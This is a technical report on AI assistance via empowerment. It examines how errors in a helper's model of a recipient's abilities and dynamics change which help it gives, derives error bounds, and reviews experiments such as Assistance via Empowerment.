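# Helping others by increasing their empowerment when the model of their actions is wrong

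## Empowerment, choice and the model a helper needs

In artificial intelligence research, assistance by empowerment is an approach in which one agent, the helper, acts to give another agent, the recipient, more influence over its surroundings. The recipient may be a person or another program. The helper does not try to find out what the recipient wants, but it needs an estimate of the effects of the recipient's actions to tell which of its own actions would widen the recipient's options. When that estimate is wrong, the help can be useless or get in the recipient's way.

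Suppose crates block every exit of a room where a person is standing, and a robot has time to clear only one. The robot could estimate the probability of each place the person might be heading, update those probabilities as the person moves, and clear the exit towards the most likely destination. *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can fail when people don't behave as the robot's model predicts, or when the true destination is missing from the robot's list. In the paper's simulated grid, a goal-guessing helper sometimes pushed a block onto the cell the person was trying to reach. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, so it never detected its mistake.

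The alternative is to clear the exit that gives the person the most new places to go. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening B and C gives the person more options, while also opening A or D adds none. The robot doesn't need to know where the person is going, but it does need to know how wide the person is and where the doors lead. In the same experiments, guessing the goal got the person there in fewer steps than this method did when the list of candidate goals was short and contained the right one.

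### From bits to empowerment

A state is a description of the whole situation at one moment, such as where the person, the robot and the crates are. In each state, an agent picks an action according to its policy, a rule that may be random. When a recipient and a helper act at once, the transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$ is the chance of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ if the recipient does $a_h$ and the helper does $a_r$.

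Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a position that is equally likely to be any of four cells has an entropy of 2 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable, $A$, reduces uncertainty about another, $S'$. It is written $I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$, where $H$ is entropy and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $S'$ that remains once $A$ is known. If someone presses a door button half the time and the door opens exactly when the button is pressed, the mutual information between the press and the door is 1 bit. It drops to 0 if the wire is cut, because the press no longer affects the door.

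Communication engineers define the capacity of a channel as the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the input can produce. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied this quantity to an agent, with its actions as the input and its later sensor readings as the output. Written for states, an agent's empowerment in state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

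where $A$ may be a single action or a sequence of $n$ actions, and $n$ is the horizon, the number of steps the calculation looks ahead.

Calculating empowerment means maximising over ways of choosing actions while holding the link from actions to outcomes fixed. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, stress that the calculation treats the agent as free to act and not bound to any habit. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, likewise use the maximising behaviour to score a state, not to predict what the human will do.

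In a world without chance, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The standard example, from a 2005 companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, is a maze on a ten-by-ten grid where the agent can step in four directions or stay put. With a horizon of five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits in the best connected (46 reachable cells). If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other, all cells get the same score.

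When outcomes are partly random, researchers usually compute the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions. On each pass, it uses the transition probabilities to measure how far each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome, then shifts probability towards the actions that differ most. It stops when the result settles.

### Effective empowerment and choice

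Real recipients do not choose their actions to maximise mutual information, so *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximum and uses effective empowerment, the mutual information under the policies that the human and the robot actually follow. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The robot's objective adds up the mutual information over the whole interaction, giving less weight to later moments, so the robot has a reason to act now so that the human has influence later.

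Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, measure "choice", which depends only on where the recipient ends up under its own policy. Discrete choice is the number of states it can end up in after $n$ steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of that end state, so a state the recipient almost never reaches counts for little. Immediate choice is the entropy of the recipient's next action. It equals one-step entropic choice if each action leads to a different next state.

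A grid example, which is not from any of these papers, shows how the measures differ. A person stands at the centre of a plus-shaped floor whose four arms are each two cells long, and can step north, south, east or west. The east arm is icy, so a step east is equally likely to end on the nearer or the farther cell. Steps in the other directions always end on the nearer cell. The person never goes south or west, and picks north or east with equal probability. The horizon is one step.

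No two of the four actions share an outcome, so empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The person uses only two of the actions, and the action taken can always be identified from the landing cell, so effective empowerment is 1 bit. The person lands in the north cell with probability one half and in each of the east cells with probability one quarter, so entropic choice, the entropy of the landing cell, is 1.5 bits. It is half a bit higher than effective empowerment because of the ice. Franzmeyer and colleagues give a general formula for effective empowerment, the mutual information under the recipient's own policy, as entropic choice minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Here that is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ bit. Without chance, the subtracted term is zero and effective empowerment equals entropic choice.

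| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Entropic choice (bits) | Discrete choice (states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| The north arm is icy too | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Crates close the south and west arms | 1.58 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| The person always steps north | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A helper that maximised entropic choice would gain half a bit by icing the north arm, even though the ice gives the person no control. A helper that maximised effective empowerment could stack its crates in the south and west arms without reducing that measure. Empowerment does fall when those arms are blocked, but a helper that maximised it might spend its time keeping open routes that the person never takes.

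The last row reflects a more general point made by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. When someone pursues a given goal by a fixed rule, their actions generate no information once the goal is given, because the actions don't vary. Any influence an observer measures in such a person comes from the goal changing between occasions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that realised influence never exceeds capacity, because the person's actual behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximisation that defines capacity.

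### What the dynamics model has to contain

The helper needs a dynamics model to score its own actions by any of these measures. This model estimates which states follow from the recipient's actions, given what everyone else does.

- The actions the recipient has. These depend on its body. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, had agents rebuild a world of blocks so as to raise their own empowerment, and agents with different bodies left different structures behind. Stairs and doors suit human legs and shoulders in the same way.
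- What each action causes. A record of which states tended to follow which actions is not enough. People carry umbrellas on days when the streets get wet, and a model built on that correlation would credit them with wetting the streets. Salge and colleagues accordingly define the channel by intervention: one sets the action and sees what changes. Observed data will do only if nothing else drives both the action and the outcome.
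- How the helper itself will behave over the horizon. In the formula of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the recipient's channel is an average over the robot's policy, $\sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$. A door that the robot props open counts as a way out only if the robot will still be holding it when the person arrives.
- How bystanders and other third parties will behave. When several agents share an environment, the empowerment of each depends on the others, and in some settings one agent can gain only at another's expense. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not carry over directly to several interacting agents.
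- For effective empowerment and choice, the recipient's policy. The helper may have this as an explicit model or only implicitly, in a sample of the recipient's past behaviour.

A helper can compute the recipient's empowerment without knowing the recipient's policy, but it must know the outcomes of actions the recipient may never have taken, which is more demanding. Franzmeyer and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring choice. They say a helper can estimate choice by watching the environment change, whereas empowerment requires knowledge of the recipient's action space and access to a simulator.

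The state used to measure choice normally includes the helper's position, so a helper that merely wandered about would add to the state's entropy and appear to give the recipient more choice. Franzmeyer and colleagues deal with this by conditioning the entropy on the helper's actions.

Someone also has to decide which features of the later state count. Salge and colleagues show why with an agent on a grid that has a pushable box in the middle. If the agent's sensors register the box, empowerment is higher near it, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If they do not, empowerment is the same in every cell, even though the box moves in the same way.

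### Where the model comes from

None of the definitions supplies the model, and Salge and colleagues state that acquiring it is outside the empowerment formalism. Either a designer provides the transition probabilities in advance, or the agent learns them by a separate technique. They say that much of the early work assumed an agent with a sufficiently accurate model. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, a later review of intrinsic motivations, describes the empowerment-maximising agent as having complete knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

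An agent's estimate of empowerment depends on the quality of its model. If the model's predictions for a state are very uncertain, the calculation treats that uncertainty as noise and gives the state a lower score. Salge and colleagues leave open how an agent could distinguish a random place from one it has not yet learned about. Coarse models have a similar effect. For example, a button might open a door when it is shut and shut it when it is open. An agent that knows the door's current position gives the button one full bit of influence. An agent that lumps the two positions together, and thinks them equally likely, calculates that the door is as likely to end up open as shut whether or not it presses the button, so it gives the button zero.

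Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had in mind an agent that computes its own empowerment and can experiment to learn what its actions do. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they had an AIBO robot dog move its head and built the model from what its camera registered. A helper has a harder task because it cannot move the recipient's limbs to see what happens. It has to watch the recipient, run simulations, or rely on what a designer wrote down.

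### Errors about goals and errors about abilities

A helper can be wrong about which outcomes the recipient wants and about which outcomes the recipient can bring about. A helper that guesses goals can make both mistakes, and even a correct guess is of little use to a robot that is wrong about where the exits lead. The formula for empowerment has no variable for the goal, so a helper that maximises empowerment cannot assume the wrong goal. This does not protect it from errors about what the recipient can do.

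The separation is less clean for effective empowerment and choice. Myers and colleagues count it as an advantage that their objective helps a person reach the states that person wants, rather than all states. It can do this because the person's policy already reflects their goals. The helper never names a goal, but if the person's wishes change, a policy estimated from their earlier behaviour is out of date.

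A helper can avoid errors about a person's goals and still fail to serve them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a case where the robot's model is exact but its help is worthless. The robot can either switch on a board of seven toggles that no candidate goal involves or let the human move towards any of four goals. Over three steps, the board gives the human 9 bits of empowerment, because at each step the human has eight options: flip one of the seven toggles or none. Access to the goals gives about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore picks the board, and the human reaches none of the goals.

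That failure comes from the objective, so a better model would not fix it. In the four-door example, the objective may be sound and the model wrong. If the robot wrongly models door A as wide enough for the person, it scores opening A as help. Seeing the person head for door C does not lower that score, because the score does not depend on where the person wants to go. Only correcting the robot's estimate of what fits through door A would lower it.

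## How an error in the model changes which help is given

The recipient sees only the helper's actions, not its scores, so an error in the dynamics model matters when it changes which action scores highest. The following example was invented for this report.

A person stands in a room with two passages leading out, and crates block both. Passage A has a step, and beyond the step are four rooms. Passage B is level and leads to two rooms. The helper has time to clear one passage, and the horizon is long enough for the person to reach any room open to them. Staying put also counts as an outcome. Nothing is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of places the person can end up.

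If the person can climb the step, clearing A gives them five possible outcomes, worth $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. Clearing B gives them three, worth $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. A helper that assumes the person can climb will clear A. If the person uses a wheelchair, they can still only stay put, so clearing A is worth $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

| Helper's assumption | Truth | Helper clears | Person gets (bits) | Person could have had (bits) |
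|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can climb | Can climb | A | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Can climb | Cannot climb | A | 0 | 1.58 |
| Cannot climb | Can climb | B | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| Cannot climb | Cannot climb | B | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The help in the second row is useless, and a small change to the example turns it into obstruction. Suppose B starts open and the crates from A can only go in B. The helper still compares 2.32 with 1.58 and moves the crates, which reduces the outcomes available to a person in a wheelchair from three to one.

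In the third row the helper has overlooked the person's ability to climb the step, so it clears B and leaves the crates in front of the step. The person loses 0.74 bits of empowerment, less than half the loss from the opposite mistake, but this mistake is harder to discover because the person never gets to show that they could have climbed the step. A helper that makes the opposite mistake clears A and can then watch the person stop at the step.

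### Errors that leave the ranking alone

Suppose the helper thinks there are twice as many rooms behind each passage as there are. It scores A at $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits and B at $\log_2 5 = 2.32$. Both scores are wrong by more than 0.7 bits, but the helper still clears the right passage. An error about only one passage can also be harmless. If the helper misses one of the four rooms beyond the step, it scores A at 2 bits, which is still higher than B's score. It would have to miss two rooms for the scores to tie and three for B to score higher.

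To put this generally, let $E(x)$ be the true empowerment that the recipient gets from the helper's action $x$, and $\hat{E}(x)$ the helper's estimate. Let $x^*$ be the best action and $\hat{x}$ the one the helper picks. Since $\hat{E}(\hat{x})$ is at least as large as $\hat{E}(x^*)$, the recipient's loss satisfies

$$E(x^*) - E(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \big[E(x^*) - \hat{E}(x^*)\big] + \big[\hat{E}(\hat{x}) - E(\hat{x})\big].$$

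The loss is at most the amount by which the helper underrates the best action plus the amount by which it overrates the action it chose. If it overrates both actions by the same amount, the two errors cancel and there is no loss.

Most errors about a person's abilities are a matter of degree. Suppose the person gets one attempt at the step, succeeds with probability $q$, and otherwise stays in the starting room. For $q$ of at least one half, working out the maximum gives clearing A a value of

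$$\log_2\!\big(1 + 4 \cdot 2^{-h(q)/q}\big) \text{ bits},$$

where $h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about an event with probability $q$. This equals the value of B when $q$ is about 0.77. A helper that assumes the person never fails will clear A, and that is the right choice for anyone who succeeds more than 77% of the time. For someone who succeeds 75% of the time it is the wrong choice, but A is still worth 1.53 bits to them, so they lose only 0.05.

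A uniform error in the model can change empowerment scores by different amounts in different states. Salge and colleagues found this in a simulation of a pendulum whose motor acts to maximise its own empowerment. When they assumed a weak motor, the hanging position scored low and the pendulum swung upright. When they raised the assumed power, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed down. In their approximation, empowerment is the largest value of $\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma_i P_i)$, where $\sigma_i$ is how strongly the agent can affect the outcome in direction $i$ and the $P_i$ are shares of a fixed total power $P$.

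An example with made-up numbers shows why the order flips. Suppose a person has one direction of control with $\sigma = 8$ in one place, and two directions with $\sigma = 3$ each in another. With a total power of 1, the single direction gives 1.58 bits of empowerment and the pair gives 1.32. With a total power of 4, the single direction gives 2.52 bits and the pair gives 2.81. So a helper that overestimates the person's strength fourfold everywhere can take them to the place where they have less empowerment.

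Even with an exact model, a helper can get the ranking wrong if it takes too few samples. In their block-building experiments, Salge and colleagues estimated empowerment by trying $m$ random action sequences and counting the different end states. The expected count is approximately $|S| - \sum_s (1-p(s))^m$, where $|S|$ is the number of reachable states and $p(s)$ is the chance that a random sequence ends in state $s$. One of their test cases has ten end states, one with a probability of 91% and nine with 1% each. By their formula, 50 samples find about 4.6 of the ten states, which gives 2.19 bits instead of the true 3.32. A place with only five end states, all equally likely, would score almost its full 2.32 bits and wrongly rank higher. With 100 samples, the expected count for the first place rises to 6.7, which corrects the ranking.

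### Two buttons with unknown wiring

A helper that knows it is uncertain about the person's abilities still has to decide how its score should account for that uncertainty. Another constructed example has two buttons and two doors. If the wiring is straight, the left button opens the left door and the right button opens the right door. If it is crossed, each button opens the opposite door. The helper gives each wiring a probability of one half, and the person will press one button once.

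Under either wiring, the person's choice of button determines which door opens, so the person has 1 bit of empowerment. But if the helper averages the two wirings into a single dynamics model, each button opens each door half the time in that model. The choice of button then doesn't affect which door opens, so the model gives an empowerment of 0.

The average comes out lower because capacity is a convex function of the channel, meaning that the capacity of a mixture of channels never exceeds the average of their capacities. To see why, let $K$ be the wiring, $A$ the button and $S$ the door, and suppose the person's choice of button is independent of the wiring. An observer who sees both the door and the wiring learns at least as much about the button as one who sees only the door. Because the wiring alone tells the observer nothing about the button, this gives

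$$I(A;S \mid K) = I(A; S, K) \ge I(A;S).$$

The inequality holds for every way of choosing buttons. Choosing the best way for each wiring separately can only raise the left side further.

Salge and colleagues state the result for an agent's own empowerment. An agent that ignores the state of the world never calculates more empowerment than one that knows part of the state, and an agent that knows part of it never calculates more than one that knows all of it. For example, the door button described earlier got a score of zero from an agent that didn't know whether the door was open.

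In that example the agent that lacks the knowledge is also the agent that acts. A helper and a recipient can know different things, and what counts is whether the person knows the wiring. If they do, they have 1 bit whatever the helper knows, and the helper should score each wiring separately and average the scores. If they don't know and get only one press, they cannot choose which door opens, and 0 is the right answer. (Someone who is sure of the wrong wiring is a separate case, because they will reliably open the door they did not want.)

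If the person can press more than once, the first press reveals the wiring, and from then on they can choose which door opens. A calculation can miss this if it fixes the whole sequence of presses in advance. Suppose only the door that opens on the second press counts. For any fixed pair of presses, that door is equally likely to be either one, so the calculated empowerment is 0 bits. But a person who sees which door opens first can choose the second, which gives them 1 bit. Salge and colleagues note that most empowerment calculations do fix the sequence in advance, and that Capdepuy showed in 2010, for one example, that allowing feedback raises the result. Communication engineers handle unknown channels similarly. In a proof in *Feedback Capacity of the Compound Channel* (2007), the sender first transmits every input symbol the same number of times, and the frequencies of the outputs give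 an estimate of the channel.

Averaging the models makes a helper undervalue anything that the person understands but the helper is unsure about. Suppose the helper can either connect the two buttons or repair a pair of levers that open the intended door 89% of the time, which makes the levers worth 0.5 bits. A helper that averages the wirings scores the buttons at 0 and repairs the levers, although the buttons would have given a person who knows their wiring 1 bit.

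The same thing can happen with the passages. Say the helper thinks there is a 72% chance that the person can climb steps. If it scores the two possibilities separately, clearing A is worth $0.72 \times 2.32 = 1.67$ bits on average, more than B's 1.58, so it clears A. If it averages the models first, it gets a person who fails at the step 28% of the time. By the formula for a single attempt, A is then worth only 1.46 bits, so the helper clears B instead. Clearing A is the right choice because people generally know whether they can climb a step.

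### How far off a score can be

In 2014 Salge and colleagues wrote that little was known about how incomplete models affect empowerment, beyond qualitative insights. Standard results on entropy give a limit on the error. The derivation here applies them to a helper's model and is not taken from a published paper.

Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance, over the recipient's actions, between the true distribution of end states and the one the helper predicts. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the helper expects an action always to succeed and it succeeds 90% of the time, the distance for that action is 0.1.

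Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, gives a short proof of an inequality that he traces to Zhang. If two distributions over the same $|S|$ states are a distance $d$ apart, their entropies differ by at most

$$f(d) = d \log_2(|S|-1) + h(d).$$

The proof uses one state drawn from each distribution, with the draws made jointly so that they agree as often as possible. They then disagree with probability $d$. Someone who knows the first state needs at most $h(d)$ bits to learn whether the second is different. If it is, they also need to learn which of the other $|S|-1$ states it is.

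Mutual information is $H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$. Hold the recipient's way of choosing actions fixed and replace the true distributions with the predicted ones. The overall distribution of end states is a weighted average over actions, so it moves by at most $d$, and $H(S')$ changes by at most $f(d)$. The second term is a weighted average of one entropy for each action, and each of those changes by at most $f(d)$ too. The mutual information is therefore off by at most $2f(d)$. Since this holds for every way of choosing actions, it also holds for the maximum:

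$$|\hat{\mathcal{E}} - \mathcal{E}| \;\le\; 2\big[d\log_2(|S|-1) + h(d)\big], \qquad d \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{|S|}.$$

With 16 end states, an error of $d = 0.01$ allows empowerment to be off by up to 0.24 bits out of a maximum of 4. *On the Continuity of the Secrecy Capacity* (2014) proves a similar limit directly for pairs of communication channels, but its larger constants allow up to 0.89 bits in this case. Neither limit depends on how many actions the recipient has, which is useful because the number of action sequences multiplies with every extra step.

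The factor of 2 allows for both entropies being wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. It can be avoided by writing mutual information as $H(A) - H(A \mid S')$, because $H(A)$ depends only on how the recipient chooses actions and so is the same under both models. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, prove that $H(A \mid S')$ changes by at most $d\log_2(|A|-1) + h(d)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The maximum that defines empowerment can be reached with no more actions than there are end states, so the limit for empowerment is $f(d)$. With 16 states and $d = 0.01$, that is 0.12 bits. For effective empowerment, $|A|$ is the number of actions the recipient actually uses, which may exceed the number of end states.

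No formula that uses only $d$ and the number of states can improve on this. With two doors and $d = 0.5$, $f(d)$ is 1 bit, which is exactly the error a helper makes when it uses the averaged model and the wiring is straight.

A helper compares at least two scores, and one may be too high while the other is too low. The ranking is therefore guaranteed only if the gap between the estimates is more than twice the limit on the error. In the passage example, there are seven places and the gap is 0.74 bits, so the simple formula guarantees the right choice only if $d$ is below about 0.019, and the tighter one only if $d$ is below about 0.043. In the earlier calculation, a helper who assumes perfect climbing still makes the right choice when the person fails up to 23% of the time. That corresponds to $d = 0.23$, about twelve times the simple formula's limit.

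The entropy inequality adds to the slack because it holds with equality only in special cases, such as when one distribution is certain of a single state and the other gives all the remaining states equal probability. Sason tightens it for cases where no single state accounts for the whole disagreement. With 16 states and $d = 0.1$, the original inequality allows the entropies to differ by 0.86 bits, while Sason's allows 0.63 if no state's probability is off by more than a quarter of $d$. *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities* (2023) lowers the limit a little further where Sason's is not exact. The doubling for the gap is also pessimistic, because one dynamics model produces both scores, and a mistake about, say, how fast the person walks may push them in the same direction.

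However, a small average error does not mean that $d$ is small, because $d$ has to cover every action that matters to the maximum, including those the person seldom takes. If someone tries the step once in a hundred moves, a helper that is completely wrong about the step but right about everything else has an average error of only 1% on the moves it observes, while $d$ for that action is 1. Errors about rare actions affect effective empowerment less, because it weights each action by how often the person takes it.

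### Longer horizons

Errors add up as the helper looks further ahead. Suppose the true and predicted distributions are a distance $d_t$ apart after $t$ steps, and the model is off by at most $\epsilon$ for any single step. Passing both distributions through the same true dynamics cannot push them further apart, and replacing the true dynamics with the model's adds at most $\epsilon$. So $d_{t+1} \le d_t + \epsilon$, and after $n$ steps the distance is at most $n\epsilon$. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a lemma on this "error amplification" with the same kind of recursion from a shared starting point.

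With 16 end states and an error of 0.01 a step, the limits are as follows.

| Steps | Largest possible $d$ | Simple limit $2f(d)$ (bits) | Tighter limit $f(d)$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.72 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 3.01 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 4.11 | 2.05 |

At ten steps the simple limit is 1.72 bits out of a maximum of 4, so the helper would need a gap of 3.44 bits to be sure of its choice. At thirty steps the limit is larger than the maximum, so it rules nothing out.

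A helper that sums its objective over a whole interaction accumulates error even faster. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a limit on how much a model error can change an agent's total reward. This limit weights the error at step $t$ by $t$, so without discounting, the weights for ten steps add up to 55.

Measured in total variation, the error grows at most linearly with the number of steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the states are, so wrongly predicting the next room is a smaller error than wrongly predicting the far end of the building. If one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most $K$, an error of $\Delta$ per step grows to at most $\Delta(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$ after $n$ steps. After ten steps, this bound is $10\Delta$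 for $K = 1$, about $26\Delta$ for $K = 1.2$, and about $4.5\Delta$ for $K = 0.8$. A corridor that funnels everyone to the same door has a small $K$, so errors about where someone was standing earlier fade.

Learned models can do much better than the worst case. *Dyna Planning using a Feature Based Generative Model* (2018) measured the total variation between a learned model and the true environment over 20-step simulations, using images of handwritten digits. It reported that the model tracked the environment remarkably well even on the longer runs. The test covered only one environment and did not involve helping anyone.

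### Experiments with wrong models

No published experiment seems to have added set amounts of error to a helper's model of the recipient's dynamics and measured how well the recipient then did. Researchers have mostly kept this kind of error out of their tests or measured it for an agent on its own. In some of their experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the helper's reward directly from the policy of the agent it was helping, so that errors in estimating state transitions would not affect the results. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), an agent learned its model while acting on it, and its estimates of its own empowerment became more accurate as the model improved.

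Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) come closer to measuring error in bits in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They estimated the effective empowerment of programs that play simple text games, where they could also calculate the true value. When they reworded the descriptions of the game states, a method that counts states was typically off by 0.30 bits in a grid game and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, because it counted each new wording as a new state. Their own method, which maps similar wordings to similar points, was off by 0.05 and 0.13. In other versions of the two games, agents that reasoned step by step averaged only 0.19 and 0.29 bits of effective empowerment, so errors as large as the counting method's could easily change how such agents rank.

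Two experiments gave helpers a wrong model of a person, though the errors concerned how the person decides or learns, and neither helper maximised empowerment. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) simulated an AI that encourages people to keep going with tasks that need long effort before any reward. The AI modelled each person as moving along a simple chain of states towards a goal. The experimenters then made the simulated people deviate from that model. For instance, they redrew a parameter at every step from a range that they widened in stages. At low levels of error, the AI's method beat its competitors in 9 of 12 tests. The method could leave out many of the reasons why people give up, as long as it measured their progress towards the goal accurately.

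In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helped a simulated person who was choosing between options while learning their rewards. The experimenters trained robots on one model of how the person learns and tested them with people who learned in other ways. Some robots with the wrong model failed to help. Simulated people who usually took the best option so far and occasionally picked at random did well only with a robot that had the right model of them, but a robot that assumed this kind of learner also helped all the other imperfect learners.

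The passage example suggests that a test of an empowerment helper might find a sudden drop in the recipient's success as the helper's model gets worse. Suppose the recipient is a reliable climber whose goal is equally likely to be any of the six rooms. As the success rate that the helper assumes falls from 100%, nothing changes until it reaches about 77%. The helper then switches from A to B, and the recipient's chance of reaching the goal drops at once from two thirds to one third. Averaging over many layouts with different thresholds would make these drops look like a gradual decline, so the experimenters would also need to record which action the helper chose in each layout.

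## Assistance via Empowerment: estimates from simulated random actions

Du and colleagues say their 2020 method is, to their knowledge, the first to use empowerment to assist real people. They tested it in a simulated grid, where a helper moves blocks out of a simulated person's way, and then in a video game with 20 human players. In both, the helper simulates many random action sequences from the current state and measures how varied the end states are.

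Such an estimate depends on facts about the person and the building. In the four-door picture, the person is too big for A, and D leads to the same place as C. Suppose also that the robot has time to open only two doors, that A leads to a room of its own, and that staying put counts as an outcome. Opening B and C gives the person three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. A robot that thinks the person fits through A gives A and B the same score, and if it opens those two, the person gets 1 bit. A robot that knows the person's size but thinks D leads somewhere new might open C and D, which also gives the person 1 bit.

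The helper learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Its reward is

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where $s_a$ is the helper's state and $s_h$ the person's. The original reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions. The second term is the helper's estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ that the designer chooses.

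Errors in the dynamics model or the objective can spoil the second term, as in the earlier examples. An error in the proxy can also spoil it, when the number the helper computes from the simulation is a poor substitute for empowerment. A better simulator corrects only the model, and calculating mutual information exactly corrects only the proxy.

### Moving blocks in a grid

In the grid, the simulated person moves greedily towards a goal cell. The blocks are too heavy for the person to move, but the helper can move a block into any adjacent open cell. The helper sees the blocks and the person but not the goal. To estimate empowerment, it samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final states of the person and the blocks. It assumes that the person can enter any adjacent open cell.

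Du and colleagues tested two layouts. In one, two blocks trap the person in a corner. In the other, the person starts in the centre with a block on each side. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps. For comparison, they also ran helpers that infer the goal from the person's moves and one that knows the goal from the start.

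| Helper | Corner: success (mean steps) | Centre: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Counts end states | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
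| Uses the variance of end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

The mean step counts exclude failed trials, so the low mean of 2.27 covers only the half of the trials in which the person reached the goal. The helper that counts end states never failed, but in the centre layout the person took 2.5 times as many steps as with a helper that knew the goal. The helper that counts end states clears the path that leads to the most places, and the person may be waiting for a different path to be cleared. These layouts had two and four blocks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later found much worse results with more blocks.

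This estimate is valid only in deterministic worlds, for which Salge and colleagues introduced it, and the grid is deterministic. The person can't move blocks, so the blocks add nothing to the count as long as the simulations leave out the helper's moves.

In these trials, the helper correctly assumed that the simulated person could enter any adjacent free cell, so the 100% success rate is what the method achieves with a correct dynamics model.

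A small constructed example shows what could happen when the helper's model of the person's actions is wrong. A person in a wheelchair is in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, with one block in the cell directly above and another in the cell directly to the right. The wheelchair can't get onto the raised floor of the cell above, but the helper doesn't know this. The person can move up, down, left and right, and the helper looks four steps ahead. It calculates that pushing the upper block up one cell would let the person reach all seven free cells, as would pushing the right-hand block one cell further right. Both pushes therefore score $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits.

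In reality, only moving the right-hand block helps. If the helper moves the upper block, the person still has 0 bits of empowerment. The helper then has no reason to move the right-hand one, because in its model the person can already go everywhere.

With a horizon of two steps, the helper would do better. Fewer cells are within reach, so moving the second block still raises the count, and the helper ends up freeing the person by accident. (Franzmeyer and colleagues later found that the method's results depend on the horizon in grids with doors and dead ends.)

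Du and colleagues suggest combining their method with goal inference. When a helper using goal inference has pushed a block onto the goal and the person is waiting beside it, switching to empowerment would make the helper move the block, because the block occupies a cell the person could otherwise enter. In the wheelchair example, the switch would achieve nothing, because the helper's score doesn't depend on whether the person moves.

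### Variance instead of a count

Counting end states doesn't work when positions are continuous. Two rollouts almost never end at exactly the same point, so 1,000 rollouts would give 1,000 end states wherever the person started. Du and colleagues therefore use a proxy in these worlds. The helper runs $N$ sequences of random actions, each $T$ steps long, puts the final states into one list and takes its variance.

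Du and colleagues compared the proxy with the known empowerment values of a pendulum and found that the two vary similarly across the pendulum's states. Both are highest when the pendulum is upright and comparatively low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. The researchers left a rigorous study of the proxy to future work.

The grid gives a cleaner test because the model and the objective stay the same and only the estimate changes. When the helper used variance instead of a count, the person took 68% more steps on average in the corner layout and 40% more in the centre. One of the 100 corner trials also failed. Du and colleagues explain that the proxy's inaccuracy can occasionally lead the helper to block the goal. One failure is too few to say much about the success rate, so the extra steps are better evidence of how much the proxy reduces the helper's usefulness.

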